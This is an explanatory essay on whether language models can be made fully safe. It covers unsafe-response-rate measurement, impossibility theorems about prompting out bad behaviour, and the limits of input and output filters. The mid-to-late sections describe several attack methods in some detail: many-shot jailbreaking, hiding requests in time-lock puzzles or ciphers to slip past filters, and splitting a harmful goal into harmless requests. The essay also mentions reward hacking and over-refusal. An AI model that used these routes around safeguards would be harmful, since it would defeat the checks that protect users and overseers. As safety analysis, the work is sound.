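# Whether general-purpose language models can be made fully safe, and what unsafe response rates mean for deploying them

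## What an unsafe response rate measures

An unsafe response rate is the share of a model's responses to a given set of prompts that a judge (a person or another model) marks as unsafe. Unsafe responses are replies or actions that break a stated safety policy. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reply to text on almost any subject. People use them to draft letters, write software and ask about symptoms, and a small share of people ask them for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm. Developers write policies that say which replies are out of bounds and train their models to follow them. The training works most of the time, but every model that testers have examined widely has given some unsafe responses.

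An organisation choosing a model will want to know whether the unsafe response rate can reach zero and, if not, what a rate of 2% or 0.1% would mean in practice. Both answers depend on what the rate counts.

### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The random draws depend on a starting number called the seed.

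Early tokens matter much for safety because a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as an answer. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of one in a thousand as the opening, about one reply in a thousand will begin that way.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful prompts. Larsen put 876 such prompts to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had a judge model classify every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed category at least once in the twenty runs. Changes were more common at higher temperatures, but 5% to 12% of prompts changed even at temperature zero. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature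 zero to inconsistency in the judge and, probably, to small differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the leading commercial models, though those models also generate replies by sampling.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the query risk of a prompt as the probability that a model answers it unsafely when sampled once. An ordinary unsafe response rate, measured with one reply per prompt, estimates the average query risk over the test prompts.

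Developers try to lower query risk both by changing the model and by adding safeguards around it. A model is first trained on large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue all sorts of documents, including harmful ones. A second stage, post-training, then makes refusals and safe answers more likely. Because the formula above gives every token some probability, post-training can make an unsafe reply very improbable but can't rule it out unless the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one.

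Developers run classifiers alongside the model. These are separate filters that inspect an exchange and can block or divert it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's description of one such system. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such handover.

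### Policy, prompts, samples and judge

To measure an unsafe response rate, a tester has to choose a policy that defines violations, a set of prompts, the number of replies to draw for each prompt, and a judge. One example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Its policy covers twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. Suppliers wrote 12,000 prompts for the official test, 1,000 per category. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test draws one reply per prompt, and an ensemble of judge models marks each reply as violating the policy or not. MLCommons keeps the ensemble's make-up secret so that nobody can tune a product to it. The score is the share of replies marked as violations.

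Each of these choices affects the unsafe response rate. For example, under AILuminate's policy, financial advice with a disclaimer is acceptable whether or not the advice is right, and so is dialogue in which a fictional robber urges on an accomplice. A policy that was stricter on either point could raise a model's rate even if its responses stayed the same.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much, and some prompts labelled harmful are not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large providers. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would not break it in two.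 Models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of the whole set without any attack, but those rates are less alarming given what the prompts ask. Wording alone can also change the result. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each harmful request. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated risk on a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

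The meaning of an unsafe response rate depends on how many replies are sampled per prompt. Many attack studies count a prompt as a success if any one of K replies is unsafe. If each reply independently has probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but they used the best of 392 replies per prompt for their own attack and only one reply per prompt for the rival.

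Two models with the same average risk can produce very different results under repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply each time it answers any of a hundred prompts, while another always gives an unsafe reply to one prompt and never to the other ninety-nine. With one reply per prompt, the expected share of prompts that get an unsafe reply is 1% for both models. With 90 replies per prompt, the expected share that get at least one unsafe reply is about 60% for the first model and still 1% for the second.

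The measured rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests and three models. A judge that checked only for stock refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a judge model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The gap is extreme because checking for refusal phrases is a crude method, but careful judges also make errors, and two reasonable ones can disagree. On one of Larsen's models, the share of prompts with changing replies was 32% under one judge model and 27.3% under another.

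Two rates are therefore comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures it properly, the condition Chouldechova and colleagues set out. The same caution applies to one developer's figures over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

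### The model and the deployed system

An unsafe response rate also applies only to the configuration tested. A deployed system includes the model's instructions, filters, tools, users and monitoring, and it can behave very differently from the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for the same model in two settings, using harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text), 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the claude.ai site, with a nearly final version of Anthropic's system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The unsafe share fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a decrease by a factor of about 11. Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models tested through the interface, but on the site it came within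 0.01 percentage points of the highest.

Both figures were measured without the further safeguards that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail meant to reduce harm, so 5.33% does not mean that one harmful request in nineteen yielded dangerous help. A company that builds on the bare interface should still start from the higher figure, because the lower one depends on instructions that are not part of the model.

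Safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Docker process, meaning to stop a piece of software, and is told that the model cannot help with killing anything. In Anthropic's test of sensitive but legitimate requests, Fable 5.1 refused none through the bare interface and only 0.34% on claude.ai, the safer configuration. The increase can be larger with classifiers, and Anthropic expects those around Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign cybersecurity work. A buyer therefore needs to know the over-refusal rate as well as the unsafe response rate.

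### Harmful prompts and all traffic

Most safety benchmarks report the rate given a harmful prompt. An operator usually also wants the rate over everything that users send, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude. Let h be the share of prompts that are harmful, f the unsafe rate on those prompts, and g the unsafe rate on all the others. The overall rate is

h × f + (1 − h) × g.

If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, 2% of those get an unsafe response and ordinary prompts never do, the unsafe response rate across all prompts is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. The same model's rate on a benchmark made up only of such harmful prompts would be 2%.

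The assumption about ordinary prompts needs checking, because they make up nearly all the traffic. If one in ten thousand of them drew an unsafe reply, the overall rate would double. Even an honest question can draw one. Under AILuminate's policy, for example, an answer to a question about a medicine is a violation if it gives advice without a disclaimer.

Developers' own tests often resemble normal use even less than a plain list of harmful requests does. OpenAI built its main safety set from conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". AILuminate uses prompts written by contractors, because recording real malicious or vulnerable users would raise privacy problems. To convert such a score into an overall rate, an operator needs an estimate of h, which depends on who the users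 are, and some reason to think the test prompts resemble what those users would type. For a determined attacker, h is close to 1, and the average over everyone else's traffic does not measure that attacker's chance of success.

### The arithmetic of volume

Even a low failure rate can produce failures regularly when a model answers many queries. With n independent queries, each with failure probability e, the expected number of failures is n × e, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)^n. Angell and colleagues use the case of one million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million. That gives one expected failure a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Over a week, the chance exceeds 99.9%.

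In the example above, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean about 100 unsafe responses a day at a million queries. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires less than 0.1% violating responses. At the same volume, a system exactly at that limit would produce about five unsafe responses a day if 0.5% of its prompts were harmful and it answered all the others safely. Smaller operators would see fewer failures, but could still expect some over a year. At 10,000 queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million per query, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% on any one day and about 97% over a year.

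Real queries are not independent. Someone who finds a prompt that produces an unsafe response will reuse it or post it, so failures arrive in clusters. The expected number of failures is still n × e, as long as e is the true average rate. But the chance of at least one failure can be lower than the formula for independent queries gives, with more failures on the days when any occur.

### Three meanings of "fully safe"

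The claim that a model is fully safe can mean different things. The strictest version is that no prompt ever elicits an unsafe response, so query risk is zero for every possible input. Tests cannot establish this because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. Ghosh and colleagues, who made the benchmark, write that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety", and the results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, describes a good grade as indicating low risk relative to a reference system, "not that it is risk free". Several theorems suggest that the strict claim is false for a broad class of models.

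A weaker claim is that failures are too rare to matter. Whether this is true depends on the unsafe response rate, the number of queries, and how bad each failure would be. For example, one rude reply among a million replies a day is less serious than one usable set of weapon instructions.

The claim can also be about a deployed system with one defined use, such as an assistant that answers bank customers' questions about their accounts, runs behind filters and cannot move money. In that case, the relevant prompts are the ones the bank's customers and attackers would send, the policy is the bank's own, and the relevant rate is the whole system's. An excellent benchmark score for the model may be neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard.

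A program that refuses every request meets the strictest claim, because it never gives an unsafe response, but it is useless. It is hard to keep the unsafe response rate very low while giving useful answers on all the subjects people want a general model to cover.

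## Proofs that a behaviour left possible can be prompted

Safety training makes unsafe replies rarer but seldom impossible. One cause is the softmax, the sampling formula, which gives every token a nonzero probability. The usual training objective has the same effect.

### Why training leaves unsafe replies possible

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward function scores replies. Training then adjusts the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model it started from. The penalty protects the abilities that the base model already has. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known optimum of this trade-off. For a prompt x and a reply y, the best possible model gives the reply the probability

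π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The earlier *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula and treats the base model as a prior belief that the reward updates.

Suppose a base model answers a harmful request 30% of the time and refuses 70% of the time. The reward r is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and λ is 0.1. Training multiplies the refusal's probability by exp(10), about 22,000, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The chance of an answer falls from 30% to about one in 51,000. Halving λ lowers it to about one in 1.1 billion. No finite reward and positive λ can lower it to zero, because exp(r/λ) is never zero, so training doesn't change the support, which is the set of replies with non-zero probability.

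A very small λ also magnifies errors in the reward function, which is usually itself a model learned from noisy human judgements. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on an ideal reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the reward's error and with 1/λ. If a developer optimises too strongly for a slightly wrong reward, the model learns to get high scores without behaving as intended.

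The formula describes a perfect optimiser, but in tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common algorithms fell well below the theoretical limit. There is better research on how much such algorithms remove from a model's abilities in reasoning than on how much they remove in safety. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports six comparisons between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions that the base models could solve, but they lost more questions than they gained. On a leg-counting puzzle, one trained model succeeded on 28% of questions at the first attempt, against 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the base model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%. Training had made some correct answers much more likely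 and others too rare to appear in about a thousand samples, though their probability was probably not exactly zero.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) traces similar changes to the first few tokens of a reply. Training mostly reranked openings already available to the base model, and forcing a different opening changed how easily the model found correct solutions. Refusals also depend heavily on how a reply opens, so the same may hold for safety training, but neither work tested that.

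### The mixture argument

Even a one-in-a-billion probability of bad behaviour can matter if a user can raise it, and Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a user can. In their framework, called behaviour expectation bounds, a scoring function gives every sentence a value between −1 (bad) and +1 (good), and a prompt's behaviour expectation is the average score of the model's replies to it. Their theorem gives conditions under which some prompt lowers this average to the level of the model's worst tendencies.

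The argument starts from the training data. A language model learns from many sources, some of which contain abuse, fraud or worse, so Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over whole texts as a weighted sum of sources. They then group the sources into two parts:

P(text) = a × P_bad(text) + (1 − a) × P_good(text).

The number a is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. In a well-trained model it is tiny.

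A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If the prompt is a page of insults, it is far more probable under P_bad than under P_good, and the model continues it mostly as P_bad would. In general, after a prompt x, the odds of the ill-behaved part against the well-behaved part are

(a / (1 − a)) × (P_bad(x) / P_good(x)).

The odds shift faster when the two parts differ more. Wolf and colleagues call the parts b-distinguishable if each further sentence drawn from P_bad adds at least b, on average, to the logarithm of P_bad(x)/P_good(x). This average increase is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With b = 1, a typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the parts are b-distinguishable, prompts of |x| sentences drawn from P_bad have an average log ratio of at least b|x|, so at least one such prompt must have a log ratio that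 high.

Suppose also that the ill-behaved part always gives bad replies, whatever the prompt. For the prompt just described, the share of good replies is then less than

1 / (1 + exp(b|x| − log(1/a))),

where log is the natural logarithm. The bound stays near one while b|x| is well below log(1/a), passes one half when the two are equal, and then falls towards zero. With b = 1 it takes these values:

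| Prompt length in sentences | Bound for a = 10⁻⁶ | Bound for a = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | above 99.99% |
| 14 | 45.4% | above 99.99% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| 28 | below 0.001% | 40.9% |
| 34 | below 0.001% | 0.2% |

The bound falls below one half at 14 sentences for a weight a of one in a million, and at 28 for one in a trillion. Cutting the weight a million-fold only doubles the prompt length needed, because that length depends on the logarithm of a. To keep the bound from falling below one half until after 1,000 sentences, a developer would have to get a below about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

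Three common defences force an attacker to write a longer prompt but do not block the attack. Under some further conditions on the two parts, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt. If the operator draws n replies and shows only the best one, the attacker needs about log(n)/b more sentences, which is five for n = 100 and b = 1.

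The same calculation applies to reward training. Suppose the base model is such a mixture, and the reward for a good reply exceeds the reward for a bad one by at most D, whatever the prompt. By the formula for the optimum, training then subtracts at most D/λ from the log odds of a bad reply. In the earlier example D/λ was 10, so with b = 1 a hostile prompt needs ten more sentences to offset the training. Training could do better only if the reward gap grew with the length of the hostile prompt, or if the trained model departed from the formula.

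### What the experiments found

Wolf and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so the researchers made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on statements that showed an undesired trait, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. They used the stand-in to generate ten prompts, each at least ten sentences long. After each sentence, they sampled 32 replies from the original chat model and classified them by hand.

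For disagreeableness, the replies turned bad after a few sentences, close to the researchers' estimate of three from the ratio log(1/a)/b. Adding a system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The chat model also tended to produce two kinds of reply, one showing the trait and one trying to avoid it, as a mixture of two distributions would.

The result depended on the format of the prompts, which weakens this support. In the successful test, the stand-in had learned to put the special markers of a user's turn between its sentences. Another stand-in, trained on the same kind of statements, separated them with line breaks, and the chat model kept behaving well when given those prompts. Wolf and colleagues used that resistance to measure b, which was about 20 for disagreeableness. The theory can accommodate both results, since the line-break prompts may be poor samples of the true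 ill-behaved part, but it did not predict which format would work.

The base version of Llama 2 13B gave bad replies after a single sentence, and its estimated b was about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that RLHF lowers a but raises b, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If b rises five-fold, log(1/a) must also rise five-fold to keep the required prompt from getting shorter. They leave the conjecture open, and two traits in one family of models are weak evidence for it.

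### The assumption that carries the result

Early versions of the abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* included the claim that for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, there are prompts that trigger it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this clearly could not be true in full generality. Shah also offered a counterexample to the theorem, but withdrew it after another reader pointed out that it relied on a misread definition. Shah still found the theorem uninformative, because it is unsurprising that enough evidence makes bad behaviour likely if the ill-behaved part stays bad after every prompt and a prompt can always supply more evidence for it. The abstract published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 adds the qualification "within the limits of this framework".

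A reader in the same exchange, possibly the one who had corrected Shah's counterexample, argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence unsafe independently with probability 1%. Unsafe behaviour would then be possible, but no prompt could make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it contains no persistently ill-behaved part. Such a part would give long runs of unsafe sentences a high probability, but the model gives a run of n unsafe sentences a probability of only 0.01ⁿ, which falls below any fixed weight a for that part as n grows.

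The weight a is therefore different from an unsafe response rate. A model that fails on 1% of harmful prompts might have an ill-behaved part that a longer prompt would bring out, or its failures might be scattered errors that no prompt would make more common. The rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Real models do respond to their prompts, so the imaginary model is an extreme case. But a model could also break the assumption by learning to disregard hostile passages, or to return to refusing after any number of bad sentences. Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by citing the varied sources of training text. They also show that simple classifiers can use a model's internal activations to separate good statements from bad, with about 95% accuracy on average over 100 behaviours. This shows that the model represents the difference, but it is weaker evidence that one part of the model stays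 bad whatever follows after a prompt has brought it out.

### How real models respond to accumulating examples

Later experiments test the assumption less directly, by filling a prompt with examples of a behaviour and measuring how quickly the model adopts it. When the behaviour is harmful, prompting a model this way is called many-shot jailbreaking. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived the curve an ideal Bayesian learner would follow and fitted it to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated weight on that behaviour still approached its maximum. Wolf and colleagues predict this pattern, and here it appears in a newer model, with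 harmful requests among the test data.

The fit does not establish that the models follow Bayes' rule. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that the models are Bayesian learners. They also trained small models from scratch and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. DPO changed more than the starting weights, and after enough of it, all the curves fitted worse. Heavy safety training might likewise stop a model from behaving like a reweighted mixture.

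Falck, Wang and Holmes tested Bayesian behaviour more strictly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They gave Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simple synthetic data in which the order of the observations carries no information. A Bayesian model's predictions should stay the same on average after it generates some of the missing observations itself. The language models' predictions drifted in some settings, which is evidence against exact Bayesian updating. This only weakly challenges Wolf and colleagues' argument, because the parts of their mixture may contain any dependence between sentences, including dependence on order. It counts more against the simplest version of that argument, in which the model infers a fixed source from independent examples. The models tested are several generations old.

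The best evidence on how fast the change happens comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions about itself. The probability of answering in character rose with the number of examples along an S-shaped curve, as the mixture argument predicts. But the evidence from N examples grew in proportion to N^(1−c), with c above zero, so later examples counted for less than earlier ones. Their formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

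The required prompt is longer if each sentence adds less evidence than the last. Take c = 0.5 for illustration, so that n sentences contribute √n to the log odds instead of n. The crossing point moves from 14 sentences to 191 for a = 10⁻⁶, and from 28 to 764 for a = 10⁻¹². Cutting the weight a million-fold now quadruples the prompt length instead of doubling it. Wolf and colleagues allow for this case in an appendix, and their conclusion still holds as long as the total evidence keeps growing without limit. If the evidence per sentence shrank faster than 1/n, the total would level off, and no prompt could produce the change when a was small enough. Greater size gave no protection in the tests by Bigelow and colleagues, where the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took on the personas after only a few examples.

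Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that steering might remedy the weakness, since their theorem concerns models with frozen weights. Bigelow and colleagues tested steering and found that, within a moderate range, it shifts the log odds by a constant amount. Under their formula, a user needs more examples to bring out a persona when the model is steered against it, but a long enough prompt still works.

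### Prompt length, truncated sampling and search

Every deployed model has a maximum prompt length, and a deployer can set a lower one. The theorem guarantees nothing if the prompt it requires is longer than the limit. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/a) at 18 to 30 and b at 5 to 20, which puts the crossing point between about one and six sentences. If those figures are roughly right for other models, a length limit strict enough to help would also stop people from pasting in a document. Limiting the length of each message would not be enough, because evidence accumulates over a conversation.

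Some decoders, the programs that choose tokens from the model's probabilities, set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability, and greedy decoding (temperature zero) keeps only the top one. Either method can turn a one-in-a-thousand unsafe opening into an impossible one for that prompt. The mixture argument still applies, because bad replies become the likely ones as the hostile prompt grows. The decoder then keeps them and may discard the refusals instead.

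Proving that a prompt exists also doesn't show that anyone can find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a proof that one of them works would be little help to someone trying them in turn. Wolf and colleagues also show that, under an extra condition on how much the log ratio varies, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the ill-behaved part will work. An attacker cannot draw from that part directly, but fine-tuned stand-ins produced working prompts for Llama 2. Anyone can build a stand-in from an open-weight model. For a closed model, an attacker has to guess what text the model associates with misbehaviour, and only tests with real attackers can show how hard that is.

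Two other impossibility results avoid the mixture assumption but make other strong assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that jailbreaks are likely to exist unless the model's replies are concentrated in an extremely safe region. It assumes, rather than proves, that an attacker can find prompts that move the distribution of replies a given distance towards harm. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) uses a property of analytic functions, which are smooth functions that equal a power series around each point. If two analytic functions agree throughout an open region, they agree throughout any connected region that contains it. One network therefore cannot exactly match one target on a region of harmful inputs and a different target on a region of benign inputs. The proof rules out only an exact match, and a close approximation might be good enough for safety.

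### Which kind of "fully safe" the theorem rules out

In the strictest sense, a model is fully safe only if no prompt can ever elicit an unsafe response. A model sampled by softmax without truncation fails this standard because it gives every response a nonzero probability, though the probability of an unsafe one may be too small for anyone to observe. Wolf and colleagues proved that, if a model fits their assumptions and accepts long enough prompts, some prompt makes it behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. Such a prompt may exist even if the model has behaved well on every prompt tested so far.

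The theorem applies to the next sentence of a reply, and longer outputs would need a different scoring function, according to the paper. It is also more about a model's tendency to misbehave than its ability to do damage. A prompt might make a model willing to explain how to build a weapon, but the explanation is dangerous only if the model knows enough to get it right. The theorem would not apply to a behaviour that a developer could remove entirely (a = 0), for example by keeping the necessary knowledge out of the training data.

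The theorem does not rule out the weaker meanings of "fully safe". Whether failures are too rare to matter depends on which prompts people send, which the theorem does not address. A deployed system with one defined use can also limit conversation length, block replies with a filter or withhold the tools that would make a bad reply harmful. Other impossibility theorems apply to filters, but this one covers only the model.

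## What filters and narrower designs can and cannot guarantee

A developer whose model does not refuse every harmful request can try to block harmful prompts and replies with filters. An input filter checks each prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. Filters add delay and cost to every exchange, so operators usually choose filters that are much smaller and faster than the model. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, this difference in computing power lets some harmful content through however the filter is trained.

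### Why a weaker filter can miss a hidden request

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an input filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, some model will obey harmful prompts written so that the filter cannot tell them from ordinary ones.

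The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the standard version, from 1996, the maker picks two secret prime numbers p and q, publishes their product n and a random number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r t times in a row, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

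Suppose p = 11, q = 23 and t = 1,000,000. The solver has to do a million squarings modulo 253. The maker works out that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, and so only has to compute r^56, which takes seven multiplications. Anyone can factor 253, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

An attacker can encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues feed these bits to a text generator in place of the random numbers it normally uses to choose words. The generator then produces an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. A model with access to the generator can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve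 the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it has to pass both or block both.

The theorem therefore depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as they seem, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 version, but newer versions are based on a problem that cryptographers believe would be hard even for such a computer.

### What the proof builds

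The proof uses an ordinary model inside a wrapper that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. No existing product works this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour is contrived. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by the co-author Greg Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that for every honest model there exists a malicious replacement that cooperates with the attacker, but it does not follow that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The theorem supports only the claim that no fast outside filter can protect every possible model. This is narrower than the reading in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that there is a way past any filter, whatever the system.

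That claim still matters to an organisation that buys a model it cannot inspect. If the developer, or someone who had tampered with the training, planted such behaviour, a filter that uses much less computation than the model might never detect it. The theorem does not rule out detection by a filter as powerful as the model, but the buyer would then have to make sure that the filter was safe too, and could ask why it was not using the filter instead.

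Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to the history of computer security. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum, a system for automated contracts, that had seemed theoretical. A cruder version of their attack has already worked on commercial chatbots. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers encoded requests in a simple cipher that the models could decode but the filters could not.

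Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the work, that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability. This goes further than their theorem, which shows that a filter that uses much less computation than the model fails for some specially built models. The theorem doesn't establish how much computation an adequate filter needs for an honestly trained model.

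Their separate result on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For any harmless model, they construct a second model whose replies no efficient filter can tell apart from the first one's. They also construct the measure of harm used in the proof, and it counts the second model's replies as harmful. The harmful content is hidden in a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve, and the measure represents what eventually happens in the world.

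Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in a reply. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. The theorem is more relevant to advice like this, whose effects appear later, than to replies that plainly break a content policy.

### Programs, codes and harmless pieces

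Two years earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had used the theory of computation to argue, in *LLM Censorship*, that filters cannot reliably judge what a text means. Language models can write programs, and Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine whether it will.

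Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues note. The theorem also rules out only perfect classification. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't verify would never pass a malicious one, but it would also block many useful programs.

Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. An encoded forbidden text is as harmful as the original to a reader who can decode it. If the key is random and as long as the message, the same encoded string could stand for any message of that length. If a filter doesn't have the reader's key, any output might encode a forbidden text, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can encode text accurately and that the filter examines only the output. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover filters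 that examine the prompt and the reply together.

A user can also split a harmful goal into harmless requests. For example, someone who wants ransomware can ask for its components in separate conversations, and a component such as code for encrypting files has ordinary uses. No single reply breaks the policy, so even a perfect filter would pass every reply and the unsafe response rate would be zero, but the user would still have the ransomware.

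This works only for users who know which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that supplies letters of the alphabet. Any harmful text can be made from letters, but a user who knows how to arrange them already has the text. The danger is greater when the parts are hard to make and easy to combine. An operator can look for suspicious combinations across one user's conversations, but not across that user's conversations with other providers.

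### Does filtering level off above zero?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether more filtering drives harmful output to zero. They used prompts from their own cybersecurity scenarios and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. For each prompt, a filter could query the model up to q times and then had to pass on one reply. The simplest filter scored the replies by risky keywords and chose the one with the lowest score. It gave these rates of harmful output:

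| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two more elaborate filters did slightly worse, with rates one to four percentage points higher at q = 64. Dutt and colleagues call the pattern a harm floor. But the rate still fell by two or three points between 16 and 64 queries for every model and filter in their table. The results show diminishing returns, but not where the rate would settle.

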